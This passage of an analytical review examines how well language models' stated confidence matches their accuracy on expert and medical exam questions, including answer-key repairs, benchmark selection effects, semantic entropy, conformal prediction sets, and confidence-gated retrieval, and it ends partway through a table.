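| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 → 32 | 59 → 27 | 20 → 50 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 → 49 | 74 → 45 | 19 → 49 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 → 46 | 70 → 39 | 14 → 48 | 36 |
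| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56 → 46 | 70 → 28 | 8 → 47 | 31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 73 → 63 | 83 → 47 | 8 → 43 | 24 |

Calibration error fell by 29 to 42 points on the repaired questions and by 7 to 10 points on the whole exam, where the drop was between an eighth and a fifth of the original error. Almost all of the improvement came from higher accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy and error add up to about 78 before the repairs and 79 after, so its average confidence hardly changed. This is expected when only the answer key changes, because the model is never shown it. Repairing questions with faulty wording raised the models' confidence by about 2 to 11 points, so their original confidence apparently reflected some of the faults.

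### Did the repairs favour the models?

Models took part in the repairs, which could have biased the new keys towards the answers that models tend to give. First, several models each tried every question eight times, and the researchers treated strong disagreement with the key as a warning sign. Then a model proposed repairs after seeing the question, the old key and earlier answers from other models, and another model chose among the candidates. Two outside teams of experts also proposed repairs independently, and human experts made the final decision. Even so, an expert who has just read a fluent argument for the models' answer may find it hard to judge the question afresh.

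The six models' accuracy ranged from about 24% to 48% on the questions that the researchers left alone or could not settle, and was between 43% and 52% on the repaired ones. Grok 4.1 did almost twice as well on the repaired questions as on the others. This pattern gives some reason for concern because it could arise if the repairers had changed the answer key towards answers that all the models share.

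It could also arise from correcting answer keys that really were wrong. A question that an expert would find easy can get through the filter if its key is wrong, because the models' correct answers don't match it. Once somebody corrects the key, even a fairly weak model gets the question right. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. That would require a sample of the repaired questions to be solved by experts who had seen neither the old key nor any model's answer.

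The bias would have to be very large to change the conclusion about calibration. If a quarter of GPT-5.2's correct answers on the repaired questions were actually wrong, its accuracy on the whole exam would fall by about 3 points and its calibration error would rise from 36 to about 39. Biased repairs make models look better calibrated than they are, so correcting for the bias would make the remaining gap larger.

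The 689 uncertain questions have the opposite effect, because they remain in the full exam with their original keys, some of which must be wrong. They are also spread unevenly across subjects. The researchers repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, and computer science, where experts can check an answer objectively. In engineering and the humanities, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers that had failed the first check stayed uncertain. The accuracy gains from repairs were largest in physics and in biology and medicine. Differences in a model's calibration between subjects on the original exam therefore partly reflect differences in how reliable the keys are.

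### Difficulty or expertise?

Even a perfect exam with no filter would leave the question of whether models are overconfident because the material is specialised or simply because it is hard for them. To separate the two, a researcher would need specialist and general questions that a given model finds equally hard. The steps would be:

1. Collect specialist and general questions in the same format, with keys that several experts have checked and without rejecting any because models can answer them.
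2. Ask the model each question many times, and use its success rate as the measure of difficulty.
3. Pair specialist questions with general ones that have the same success rate.
4. Ask the paired questions again in new runs, this time collecting confidence, and compare the overconfidence gaps.

The last step needs new runs because a question's low success rate in the first batch may be partly due to bad luck, and reusing those answers would bring back the selection problem. If the gap were the same for both kinds of question, difficulty would be enough to explain it, while a larger gap for specialist questions would mean that expertise matters apart from difficulty.

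None of the main comparisons has this design. LifeEval's questions require no expertise, and the hard questions used by Han and colleagues and by Bhattacharyya and colleagues differ from the easier ones in more than subject matter. Some of the data for a better study already exist. Stanford's AIMS Lab has published a table of right and wrong answers by 19 models on 1,792 questions from Phan and colleagues' exam, covering 39% of the model-question pairs. The table could help grade the specialist questions by difficulty, but it has no confidence ratings or matching general questions.

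When given no answer options, the three smallest models in Chhikara's study were about as inaccurate and as badly calibrated on SimpleQA as the launch models were on Humanity's Last Exam. Few SimpleQA questions need professional training, so models can be this overconfident without specialist material. The comparison is loose, because it draws on separate studies with different models and prompts, and because SimpleQA also sought out questions that were hard for models.

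The law school logic puzzles avoid that last problem because they were written to test people. GPT-4o's overconfidence gap on them was 50 points, so a gap that large can appear on questions that need no specialist knowledge and weren't selected to defeat language models.

### What remains of the gap

Faulty questions explain a minor part of the calibration error. After the repairs, the six models still had errors of 32 to 63 points. Random confidence numbers would give errors of roughly 29 to 36 points at the same levels of accuracy, so none of the models clearly does better than random even on the corrected exam.

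Selection accounts for an unknown share of the remaining gap. That share could be large for models that make the same mistakes as the models used in the filter, and it probably shrinks as newer models come to differ from them. The puzzles and the submission counts make it unlikely that selection accounts for the whole remainder. But an engineer or a doctor who asks ordinary specialist questions should expect a smaller gap than the one measured on the exam, because nobody has filtered out the questions that models can answer.

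Most of the remaining gap looks like the usual pattern on hard questions, where confidence falls less than accuracy does. The exam's results don't show whether specialist subject matter adds to the gap.

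## What have studies of medical questions found?

An average over a broad expert exam can hide differences within a single profession. Medicine is the best field for studying these differences, because researchers have sorted thousands of exam questions by specialty and measured models' confidence on them in several ways. Most of these questions come from licensing and entrance exams. Few people without medical training could answer them, but they mostly test what any doctor should know rather than specialist knowledge.

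### Stated confidence on licensing questions

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models on 655 licensing-exam questions in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. GPT-4 reworded each question twice, which made 1,965 in all. For each question, the models divided 100% among the four options. The table shows six of the models:

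| Model | Confidence when right (%) | Confidence when wrong (%) | Average confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.5 | 67.4 | 69.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o | 64.4 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 84.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 59.5 | 53.6 | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.6 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 74.4 | 76.4 | 75.5 | 46.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B were underconfident, while the other three were overconfident by 18 to 33 points. All 12 models were at most 6 points more confident when right than when wrong. GPT-4o's 5-point difference corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.6, if its confidence scores roughly follow bell curves.

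Accuracy varied by specialty. GPT-4o answered 84% of questions correctly in psychiatry and 71% in both internal medicine and surgery. Across models and specialties, higher accuracy went with lower confidence (a correlation of −0.40). The correlation mostly reflects differences between models, so it doesn't show that a given model is more confident when it is wrong.

The way researchers ask for confidence may also affect measured calibration. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, asked GPT-4o for a single confidence score on each of 500 questions from MedMCQA, the Indian entrance-exam set. It was overconfident by 12.5 points, whereas it had been underconfident by 11 points when asked to divide 100% among the options. The questions also differed, so the change in prompt may not explain the whole difference.

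### Sampling agreement in eleven fields

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared four measures of confidence on 1,810 questions, 870 from six common specialties and 940 from five less common fields. They tested ten open models: six general, two reasoning, and two with further training on biomedical text.

The measures were average token probability, the probability of the whole answer, confidence stated in reply to a second prompt, and semantic entropy. To calculate semantic entropy, the researchers had each model answer every question ten times, with the options in a new order each time, and grouped its answers by the option chosen. Semantic entropy gave the best results overall, for both calibration and ranking, but grouping answers by option is easier than grouping them in free conversation, where their wording varies.

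The researchers also reran the test with more random sampling (a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6). The results for semantic entropy were:

| Model | Type | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | General | 42 | 0.868 | 0.101 |
| Mistral 7B | General | 47 | 0.665 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 58 | 0.806 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | General | 60 | 0.708 | 0.040 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 77 | 0.858 | 0.036 |
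| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 78 | 0.873 | 0.040 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Reasoning | 77 | 0.898 | 0.119 |
| s1.1-32B | Reasoning | 84 | 0.852 | 0.081 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | Biomedical | 67 | 0.781 | 0.030 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Biomedical | 70 | 0.856 | 0.093 |

In the main experiment, the smallest model (3 billion parameters) ranked its answers best but was among the worst calibrated. Its lead in ranking was statistically significant but disappeared in the rerun, where two 70-billion-parameter models did better. Even so, it ranked its answers about as well as models more than twenty times its size, though fewer than half of its answers were correct. One possible reason is that a weak model often guesses, and its guesses vary from run to run, while a strong model may repeat its few errors.

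Running a model ten times per question takes a lot of computation, so for the two reasoning models, Testoni and Calixto tried to predict errors from a single answer. They used its length, the number of questions the model asked itself and how often it wrote "Wait". After they fitted this method on 40% of the questions, it did almost as well as semantic entropy on the rest. In the less common fields, it still worked for DeepSeek-R1-70B but helped little for s1.1-32B.

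### Differences between specialties

The next table shows average accuracy for the ten open models and results for GPT-4.1, one of three OpenAI models Testoni and Calixto also tested. The AUROC again comes from semantic entropy.

| Field | Questions | Open models' accuracy (%) | GPT-4.1 accuracy (%) | GPT-4.1 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroenterology | 145 | 68 | 90 | 0.75 |
| Cardiology | 145 | 69 | 89 | 0.90 |
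| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 145 | 71 | 90 | 0.75 |
| Neurology | 145 | 68 | 88 | 0.75 |
| Infectious diseases | 145 | 67 | 89 | 0.76 |
| Paediatrics | 145 | 69 | 90 | 0.84 |
| Biomedical engineering | 143 | 79 | 89 | 0.81 |
| Clinical laboratory science | 372 | 81 | 93 | 0.71 |
| Clinical psychology | 106 | 84 | 94 | 0.95 |
| Occupational therapy | 189 | 81 | 89 | 0.88 |
| Speech-language pathology | 130 | 31 | 31 | 0.50 |

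Four of the five less common fields were easier for the open models than any of the common specialties. A rare field doesn't necessarily have hard questions, and the questions for the less common fields came from a separate collection of mock tests and practice exams.

Outside speech-language pathology, GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changed from field to field, but its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Some of that range is probably due to chance, since a model that gets 94% of 106 questions right makes only six or seven errors, too few to measure AUROC precisely. Among the open models, DeepSeek-R1-70B had the lowest calibration error in about half of the fields. In paediatrics, it was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B (89% against 85%) but worse calibrated.

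Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, found differences between specialties in newer models too. They asked six models 100 MedMCQA questions from each of 20 specialties and had the models state their confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.060 and 89% accuracy. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.063 and 91% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident, with an ECE of 0.094.

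Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Accuracy was also highest for skin diseases and lowest for social and preventive medicine, so the hard-easy effect could again explain the difference. Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, and they suggest that some answers in preventive medicine may be ambiguous. The lowest ECE is also close to what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance. With 100 questions, such a model with 90% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.02 if all its answers fell into one bin, and more if they were spread over several.

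### A suspicious result in speech-language pathology

All ten open models got between 27% and 35% of the speech-language pathology questions right, where guessing would give 25%. The three OpenAI models all got 31%. Testoni and Calixto note that the creators of the question set had also found scores near chance, but don't examine the answer key.

If the questions were merely difficult, the largest models should have done much better than the smallest, as they did in other fields. A scrambled key would fit the scores better. Suppose that a share $f$ of the official answers are random letters, and that a model's true accuracy is $a$. Its score would be

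$$(1-f)\,a + 0.25\,f$$

With $f = 0.9$, a model that is actually right 90% of the time would score 31.5%, and one that is right 60% of the time would score 28.5%. GPT-4.1 scored 31.2% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 28.5%. A scrambled key would also explain why GPT-4.1's confidence was unrelated to whether its answers matched the key.

This evidence is circumstantial, since badly worded questions could have a similar effect. A speech-language pathologist could resolve this by answering the 130 questions without seeing the answer key. Until then, these scores are poor evidence that models lack knowledge of the field.

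The calibration results for the OpenAI models contain a separate error. In speech-language pathology, the average of GPT-4.1's ECE and Brier score is given as 0.016, so the Brier score can't exceed 0.032. But a perfectly calibrated model with 31% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.5 would have a Brier score of about 0.21. This also casts doubt on the very low calibration errors reported for these models in other fields.

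### Question types and prediction sets

Testoni and Calixto also used Llama 3.1 70B to sort the questions into six types. The open models' average accuracy was 79% on definitions, 73% on diagnostic tests, 69% on diagnosis, 68% on treatment, 61% on procedures and 65% on everything else. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the harder types. OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate model on procedures, at 71.5%, but its confidence on them was the worst calibrated and the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones.

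DeepSeek-R1-70B got only 63% of the questions on procedures right, compared with at least 86% in each of the other four categories. The suspect answer key could account for much of the difficulty with procedures. Based on the study's published percentages, only about 5 of the 870 questions from common specialties concerned procedures, so nearly all the procedure questions came from the less common fields, which include speech-language pathology.

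A model can also express uncertainty by giving the user a set of plausible answers instead of one answer with a score. The researchers used a technique called *conformal prediction* to build such sets for the common specialties. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the set contained every option the model chose often enough. The researchers chose the cut-off using separate questions with known answers, aiming for sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time.

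| Model | Times an option must appear in 20 answers | Sets containing the right answer (%) | Range across specialties (%) | Average options per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 85.5 | 83.3–89.7 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 5 | 93.8 | 91.0–96.6 | 1.18 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 4 | 90.1 | 86.2–92.4 | 1.40 |

DeepSeek-R1-70B reached the 90% target in every specialty with small sets. OpenBioLLM-70B reached it overall but not in infectious diseases, gastroenterology, or obstetrics and gynaecology. The method is designed to reach 90% on average over all questions, not in each specialty.

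Llama 3.1 70B missed the coverage target in every specialty, although its calibration with semantic entropy was good. Its overall shortfall on 870 questions is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so the questions used to set the cut-off probably differed in some way from the test questions. Its coverage ranged by question type from 80% for definitions to 87% for diagnostic tests and treatment, but the figure for definitions appears to be based on only 15 questions.

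### Does biomedical training help?

Further training on medical text doesn't consistently make a model's confidence more reliable. In Testoni and Calixto's rerun, the 8-billion-parameter biomedical model was more accurate and slightly better calibrated than the general Llama model of the same size, but its confidence was slightly worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. At 70 billion parameters, the biomedical model was less accurate than both general models and had more than twice their calibration error. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of medical training, because the general models are later versions of Llama than those the biomedical models were built on.

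Omar and colleagues made a closer comparison, between Llama 3 70B and a related biomedical model, OpenBioLLM. Llama got 63% of questions right with an average confidence of 57%, while OpenBioLLM got 59% right with an average confidence of 78%. OpenBioLLM was equally confident whether it was right or wrong. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) reports no difference between a small Qwen model and its medical version, which both got 40% of MedQA questions right with a confidence of 90%.

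*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) says that adapting a model to medicine may make it poorly calibrated, which is a problem because users are most likely to believe its high-confidence answers. This would fit the earlier finding that post-training can damage calibration, although none of these comparisons shows which part of the extra training is responsible.

### Missing information and missing answers

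Exam questions nearly always include enough information and a correct option. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested what happens without these in two experiments on their 500 MedMCQA questions. In the first, they added warnings that the case might be incomplete, the strongest of which told the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. Average confidence fell only slightly between no warning and the strongest one, from 90.9% to 89.5% for GPT-4o and from 80.9% to 79.8% for GPT-5.

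The researchers conclude that the models failed to recognize the uncertainty. But they hadn't removed any information from the cases, and accuracy stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model should have kept roughly the same confidence. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) did vary the evidence in 45 invented cases and found that confidence fell when information was missing.

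In the second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Confidence before (%) | Confidence after (%) | Chose "insufficient information" (%) | Wrong with high confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81 | 69 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 86 | 38 | 43 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90 | 87 | 37 | 42 |
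| Llama 3 8B | 91 | 97 | 16 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 100 | 24 | 76 |

(The published last figure for Llama is higher than its total share of wrong answers, so it can't be right.)

Three of the models chose the new option less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. GPT-5 rarely chose it but was much less confident than before, so it made fewer high-confidence errors than the others. The option's wording may have contributed to the low rates. For example, a question that asks which organ produces insulin still gives enough information to answer it when "pancreas" is missing from the list of options.

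*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used clearer wording. When the right answer was missing, the extra option was "None of the other answers is correct", and the prompt mentioned that there was such an option. Claude Opus 4.8 chose it for 82 of 100 MedQA questions. When the context was missing, it correctly chose "not enough information" for 80 of 100. Opus is also newer than the models in the other study, so the wording may explain only part of the difference.

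Griot and colleagues argued in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that language models lack the *metacognition*, or ability to judge their own knowledge, needed for reliable medical reasoning. Their benchmark, MetaMedQA, has 1,373 questions, each with the options "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". The first is correct for 115 questions and the second for 162. Of these 277 questions, 100 are about an organ that doesn't exist. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) reported in *Jev in Medicine* that GPT-4o recognized only 3.7% of the unanswerable questions, but 44% to 52% when warned about them in the prompt.

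Two later studies ran newer models on the same benchmark. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.5, and Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested GPT-6 Sol.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | ECE | AUROC | Unanswerable questions recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.4 | 79.7 | 0.276 | 0.582 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9 | 91.2 | 0.062 | 0.819 | 56.2 |
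| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7 | 97.3 | 0.146 | 0.801 | 8.6 |

GPT-6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.5 but had more than twice its calibration error and recognized far fewer unanswerable questions. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because GPT-5.5 was also asked whether more information was needed, which could have had the same effect as the warning to GPT-4o.

GPT-6 Sol's overconfidence came largely from the unanswerable questions. It got 148 of those 162 questions wrong, which made up most of its 237 errors. It answered about 93% of the other 1,211 questions correctly. If its confidence on those was close to its overall average, it was overconfident by about 5 points on them, compared with 15 points on the whole benchmark.

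### From the exam to the clinic

Good calibration on a licensing exam shows that a model's confidence is reliable on well-documented material that it mostly gets right. It is weaker evidence about rare diseases, and comparing MedQA with the specialist-board questions in MedXpertQA is a more demanding test. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) compared exam questions with diagnostic cases in rheumatology. GPT-6 Sol got 99.4% of 172 exam questions right, but only 76.9% of 52 cases in which it had to choose the diagnosis from a list.

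They also tested Jev, a model that writes no text and gives a probability for each option on a fixed list. Its average confidence was within 2 points of its accuracy on the exam, but 16 points too high on the cases. When it gave an answer a probability of at least 90%, it was right 98.5% of the time on the exam, but only 11 out of 13 times on the cases. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, did better, with 21 of 22 right. Thirteen answers are too few for a precise estimate. Most of the cases also came from published reports of rare diseases and other difficult diagnoses, so they were harder than a rheumatologist's usual work.

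Harder cases don't always produce a larger gap between confidence and accuracy. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave GPT-6 Sol 915 diagnostic cases, chosen partly because they were hard for language models. The model was overconfident by 8 points on these cases, compared with 14 on questions about research abstracts. The answer keys for the abstract questions may be debatable, because a single human annotator matched them only 78% of the time, about as often as GPT-6 Sol did.

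Questions about medical images add another source of error. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) found that eight open models were overconfident by 19 to 34 points on questions about scans and X-rays, and that larger models were not consistently better calibrated. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that the stated confidence of two small models was not useful for telling right answers from wrong ones on image questions that required several steps of clinical reasoning.

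Exam questions also leave out much of what a doctor does. Someone else has already examined the patient, decided which findings matter and listed the possible answers. In 18 of the 70 cases that Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues took from an existing benchmark, the list didn't contain the correct diagnosis, so any confident choice from it was wrong. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* contrasts models' high exam scores with their weaker results in simulated practice and in recommendations for real emergency-room patients. A 2026 study of 21 models found that their reasoning was limited in initial diagnosis, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*.

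What counts as correct is less clear outside an exam. If a model answers "vasculitis" (inflammation of the blood vessels) and the patient has one particular form of it, the answer may be specific enough to choose the next test but too vague to choose a treatment. A confidence of 80% in that answer can't be checked until someone decides which of these purposes the answer has to serve.

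## Does confidence still separate right from wrong answers on specialist questions?

An overconfident model can still be useful if its less confident answers are more often wrong. Two studies from late 2026 differ on whether this pattern holds as questions get more specialised. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, found that it disappears on specialist-level medical questions, while Kapikiran and colleagues found that it hardly changes between general and medical questions.

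### A collapse on MedXpertQA

She and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, 500 questions from each of three sets. They measured confidence mainly by the *margin*, the difference between the probabilities of the model's two most likely answer letters. The model also answered each question with five retrieved documents added to the prompt.

| Question set | Options | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with retrieval (%) | AUROC of the margin |
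|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 4 | 72.2 | 74.6 | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical part | 3–10 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA | 10 | 14.8 | 26.0 | 0.506 |

On MedXpertQA, the model scored only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing, and its confidence margin did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

None of the five confidence signals tested on 200 of the MedXpertQA questions reliably ranked right answers above wrong ones. The margin, the highest letter probability and the entropy of the letter probabilities all had an AUROC of about 0.39. Confidence stated on a scale from 1 to 5 also scored 0.39, and agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.52. The first three signals are all calculated from the same letter probabilities, so this is closer to a test of three signals than of five.

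Only two of the five listed attempts to correct the margin used new information, which was how closely each question resembled those in MedQA. Their AUROCs were 0.503 and 0.507. Another of the five was the uncorrected margin, with an AUROC of 0.506. The remaining two could not have recovered a missing signal, because reversing the scores only turns 0.506 into 0.494, and stretching them without changing their order leaves the AUROC the same.

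### Looking things up only when unsure

The result matters for systems that search for sources only when the model seems unsure, which saves time and avoids distracting the model with irrelevant text. In She and colleagues' version, the model first answers from memory. If the margin is above a threshold, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, it retrieves documents and asks the model again.

A system that searches when its confidence is low needs that confidence to be low on the questions where a search would help. On MedXpertQA, searching raised accuracy by 11.2 points, but confidence did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Searching added only 2.4 points on MedQA, where confidence did distinguish them.

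When a model's confidence decides whether it searches, confidence that is too high does more damage on MedXpertQA than confidence that ranks answers badly. Retrieval corrected 66 wrong answers and made 13 right ones wrong, which implies a gain of 10.6 points, slightly less than the published 11.2. A perfect system would have skipped the search for those 13 questions and gained 13.2 points, so searching every time captures most of the benefit. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.15 would have an AUROC of 0.5, but it would still search every time.

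The study's figures for the selective system conflict. In the comparison of signals, the system got 17.5% to 19.0% of answers right, against 27.0% when it always searched. But She and colleagues say they report the best threshold between 0 and 1. A threshold of 1 means searching practically every time, so the best result should be about 27.0% or higher. In another analysis, the selective system got 26.0% right, the same as always searching. The lower figures probably come from fixed thresholds.

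She and colleagues recommend searching by default when nobody has checked a model's confidence on that type of question. That advice suits a weak model on hard questions, but not every case. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) reports that conventional retrieval reduced most models' accuracy, including a 5-point drop for GPT-5.4 on difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. Retrieval generally helped less as models got better. On general questions, *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) concludes that always searching "is not a safe default" and that searching only when the margin is small works better.

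The size of the 11.2-point gain may also depend on the documents searched, which came from MedQA's training set of licensing-exam material. MedXpertQA draws partly on questions for the same US exam, so the search may have found closely related questions. A hospital system that searches clinical guidelines could see a larger or smaller gain.

### How precise are these AUROCs?

AUROC is imprecise when there are few right answers or few wrong ones. If confidence carries no signal, the standard error for $n_R$ right and $n_W$ wrong answers is

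$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_R + n_W + 1}{12\, n_R\, n_W}}$$

With 30 right answers out of 200, this is 0.057. An AUROC of 0.391 is then 1.9 standard errors below 0.5, and a useless signal would land at least that far from 0.5 about 6% of the time. She and colleagues call such signals "anti-predictive", meaning that confidence is higher on wrong answers, but this is weak evidence for it. (The formula assumes no ties. A five-point scale produces many, which makes the standard error for stated confidence somewhat smaller.)

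The margin's AUROC on MedXpertQA also varies within the study. It is 0.506 in the main results, 0.45 in a comparison of the three letter-based signals, and 0.391 on the 200 questions. If the 200 were a random sample of the 500, the difference between 0.391 and 0.506 would be about 2.6 standard errors. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, so the runs may have differed in some other way. The main result has a standard error of 0.036, so the true AUROC could plausibly be between about 0.43 and 0.58. The margin may therefore have kept a weak signal, but not one as strong as on MedQA.

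She and colleagues also tested the stated confidence of five larger models, on 200 questions from each set:

| Model | Errors on MedQA | AUROC on MedQA | Accuracy on MedXpertQA (%) | AUROC on MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 11 | 0.869 | 57.5 | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 0.842 | 45.0 | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26 | 0.815 | 31.0 | 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 | 0.542 | 41.0 | 0.408 |
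| Kimi-K2.6 | 18 | 0.461 | 30.5 | 0.493 |

DeepSeek and Kimi already had AUROCs near 0.5 on MedQA, so comparing the two sets can't show a collapse for these models. Their MedQA figures are also very imprecise. DeepSeek made only 8 errors, which gives its AUROC a standard error of about 0.10. AUROC is undefined for a model that makes no errors, as happened when Nazzal ran GPT-5.5 on a set of invented medical cases.

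The other three models give the best evidence of a real collapse in AUROC. It fell by 0.26 to 0.30, while the standard error on MedXpertQA is only about 0.04. These models also answered 31% to 58% of the MedXpertQA questions correctly, so they were not just guessing. They were about as accurate on the medical part of MMLU-Pro as on MedQA, but their AUROCs there were only 0.63 to 0.67. This suggests that something other than low accuracy can also make confidence worse at separating right from wrong answers, though these figures are also based on few errors.

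### Five models that show no decline

Kapikiran and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and four open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA. They scored confidence in nine ways. Some methods rated a single answer, as P(True) does, while others had the model write four answers and then compare or rate them. Average accuracy for the single answers fell from 54% on TruthfulQA to 47% on MMLU and 31% on MedMCQA.

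For their main comparison, they picked the best of the nine methods for each model and question set after seeing the results. This favours high AUROCs and could hide a decline, because a different method can win each time. Their full results make it possible to hold the method fixed. Averaging the AUROC over the five models gives:

| Method | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
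| Token probability, corrected for length | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Rate each of four answers separately | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Choose among four answers | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Choose, then rate, allowing for "none of the above" | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Best method for each model, picked afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Choosing the best method after seeing the results raised the scores, but it did not cause them to be similar across benchmarks. For each of the nine methods, the average change across models from TruthfulQA to MedMCQA was between −0.03 and +0.09. Individual models varied more. With P(True), GPT-4.1 fell from 0.71 to 0.64, while the smallest model, Ministral-3-3B, rose from 0.57 to 0.65.

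A more serious weakness of the comparison is its use of TruthfulQA for general knowledge. TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions, so a model may well be confident in its wrong answers, which could keep AUROC low on the general questions. Ordinary trivia might have given a higher AUROC, and the medical results would then have looked like a decline. The specialist benchmark, MedMCQA, is an entrance-exam set and much less specialised than MedXpertQA. The study therefore shows that confidence can remain modestly useful for ranking answers on exam-level medicine, but it does not test the kind of question on which She and colleagues found a collapse.

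The researchers also removed the answer options from MMLU and MedMCQA. Some exam questions make no sense without them, such as "which of the following is *not* a cause". The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes converting MedQA questions in the same way, but excluding those that asked for an exception or the least likely option. Kapikiran and colleagues mention no such screening. GPT-4.1 got at most 45% of MedMCQA right in their test, whereas the older GPT-4o gets about 76% with options. If models are less confident on questions that are obviously incomplete, their errors on those questions would raise the AUROC without showing any insight into medicine.

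One of the five models, gpt-oss-120b, also graded the answers from all five. It graded them against the official answers, which is much easier than judging an answer unaided. Its own P(True) scores had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level, on all three sets.

### Lucky guesses

The number of answer options could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses at random among $K$ options on the rest. If its accuracy is $a$, the share of its right answers that are lucky guesses is

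$$\frac{1-a}{a\,(K-1)}$$

No confidence score can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one in advance. Even a model that always knows when it is guessing therefore has an expected AUROC of only

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1-a}{2a\,(K-1)}$$

For Qwen2.5-32B, this limit is 0.94 on MedQA and 0.68 on MedXpertQA, where about 64% of its right answers would be lucky guesses. On MedQA, the AUROC of its margin was about two-thirds of the way from 0.5 to the limit. The same proportion on MedXpertQA would give an AUROC of 0.62. Guessing would then explain about 0.16 of the 0.28 drop in AUROC between the two benchmarks, but the observed 0.506 is still about three standard errors below 0.62. This is only an approximation, because real models don't guess evenly among the options.

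Guessing explains much less of the fall in AUROC for the larger models. GLM-5.1's AUROC on MedXpertQA was 0.538, well below its limit of 0.93. The questions in Kapikiran and colleagues' study had no options to guess from, so a model that got only 20% of them right could still have known most of those answers. This may be why AUROCs in that study didn't fall with accuracy.

*Just how sure are you?* reports AUROCs of about 0.5 on MedXpertQA's image questions, even for a method that reached 0.93 on an easier set. But the models got only 20% to 24% of these five-option questions right, close to chance, and lucky guesses limit AUROC to about 0.6 at 24% accuracy. The results therefore add little evidence that confidence fails for any reason other than guessing.

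### Removing the confident right answers

The way MedXpertQA was built may also have directly made confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In *MedXpertQA*, Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) cut 26,675 text questions to 2,455. As part of the filtering, they had three small models answer every text question four times each, and removed a question as too easy if any one model got it right all four times. One of the three was Qwen2.5-7B, from the same family as She and colleagues' main model.

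A question that a model answers the same way every time is usually one on which it has high confidence. The filter therefore discards confident right answers and keeps confident wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half with high confidence and half with low, and the filter removes 400 that it answers correctly with high confidence:

| | Right, high confidence | Wrong, high confidence | Right, low confidence | Wrong, low confidence | AUROC |
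|---|---|---|---|---|---|
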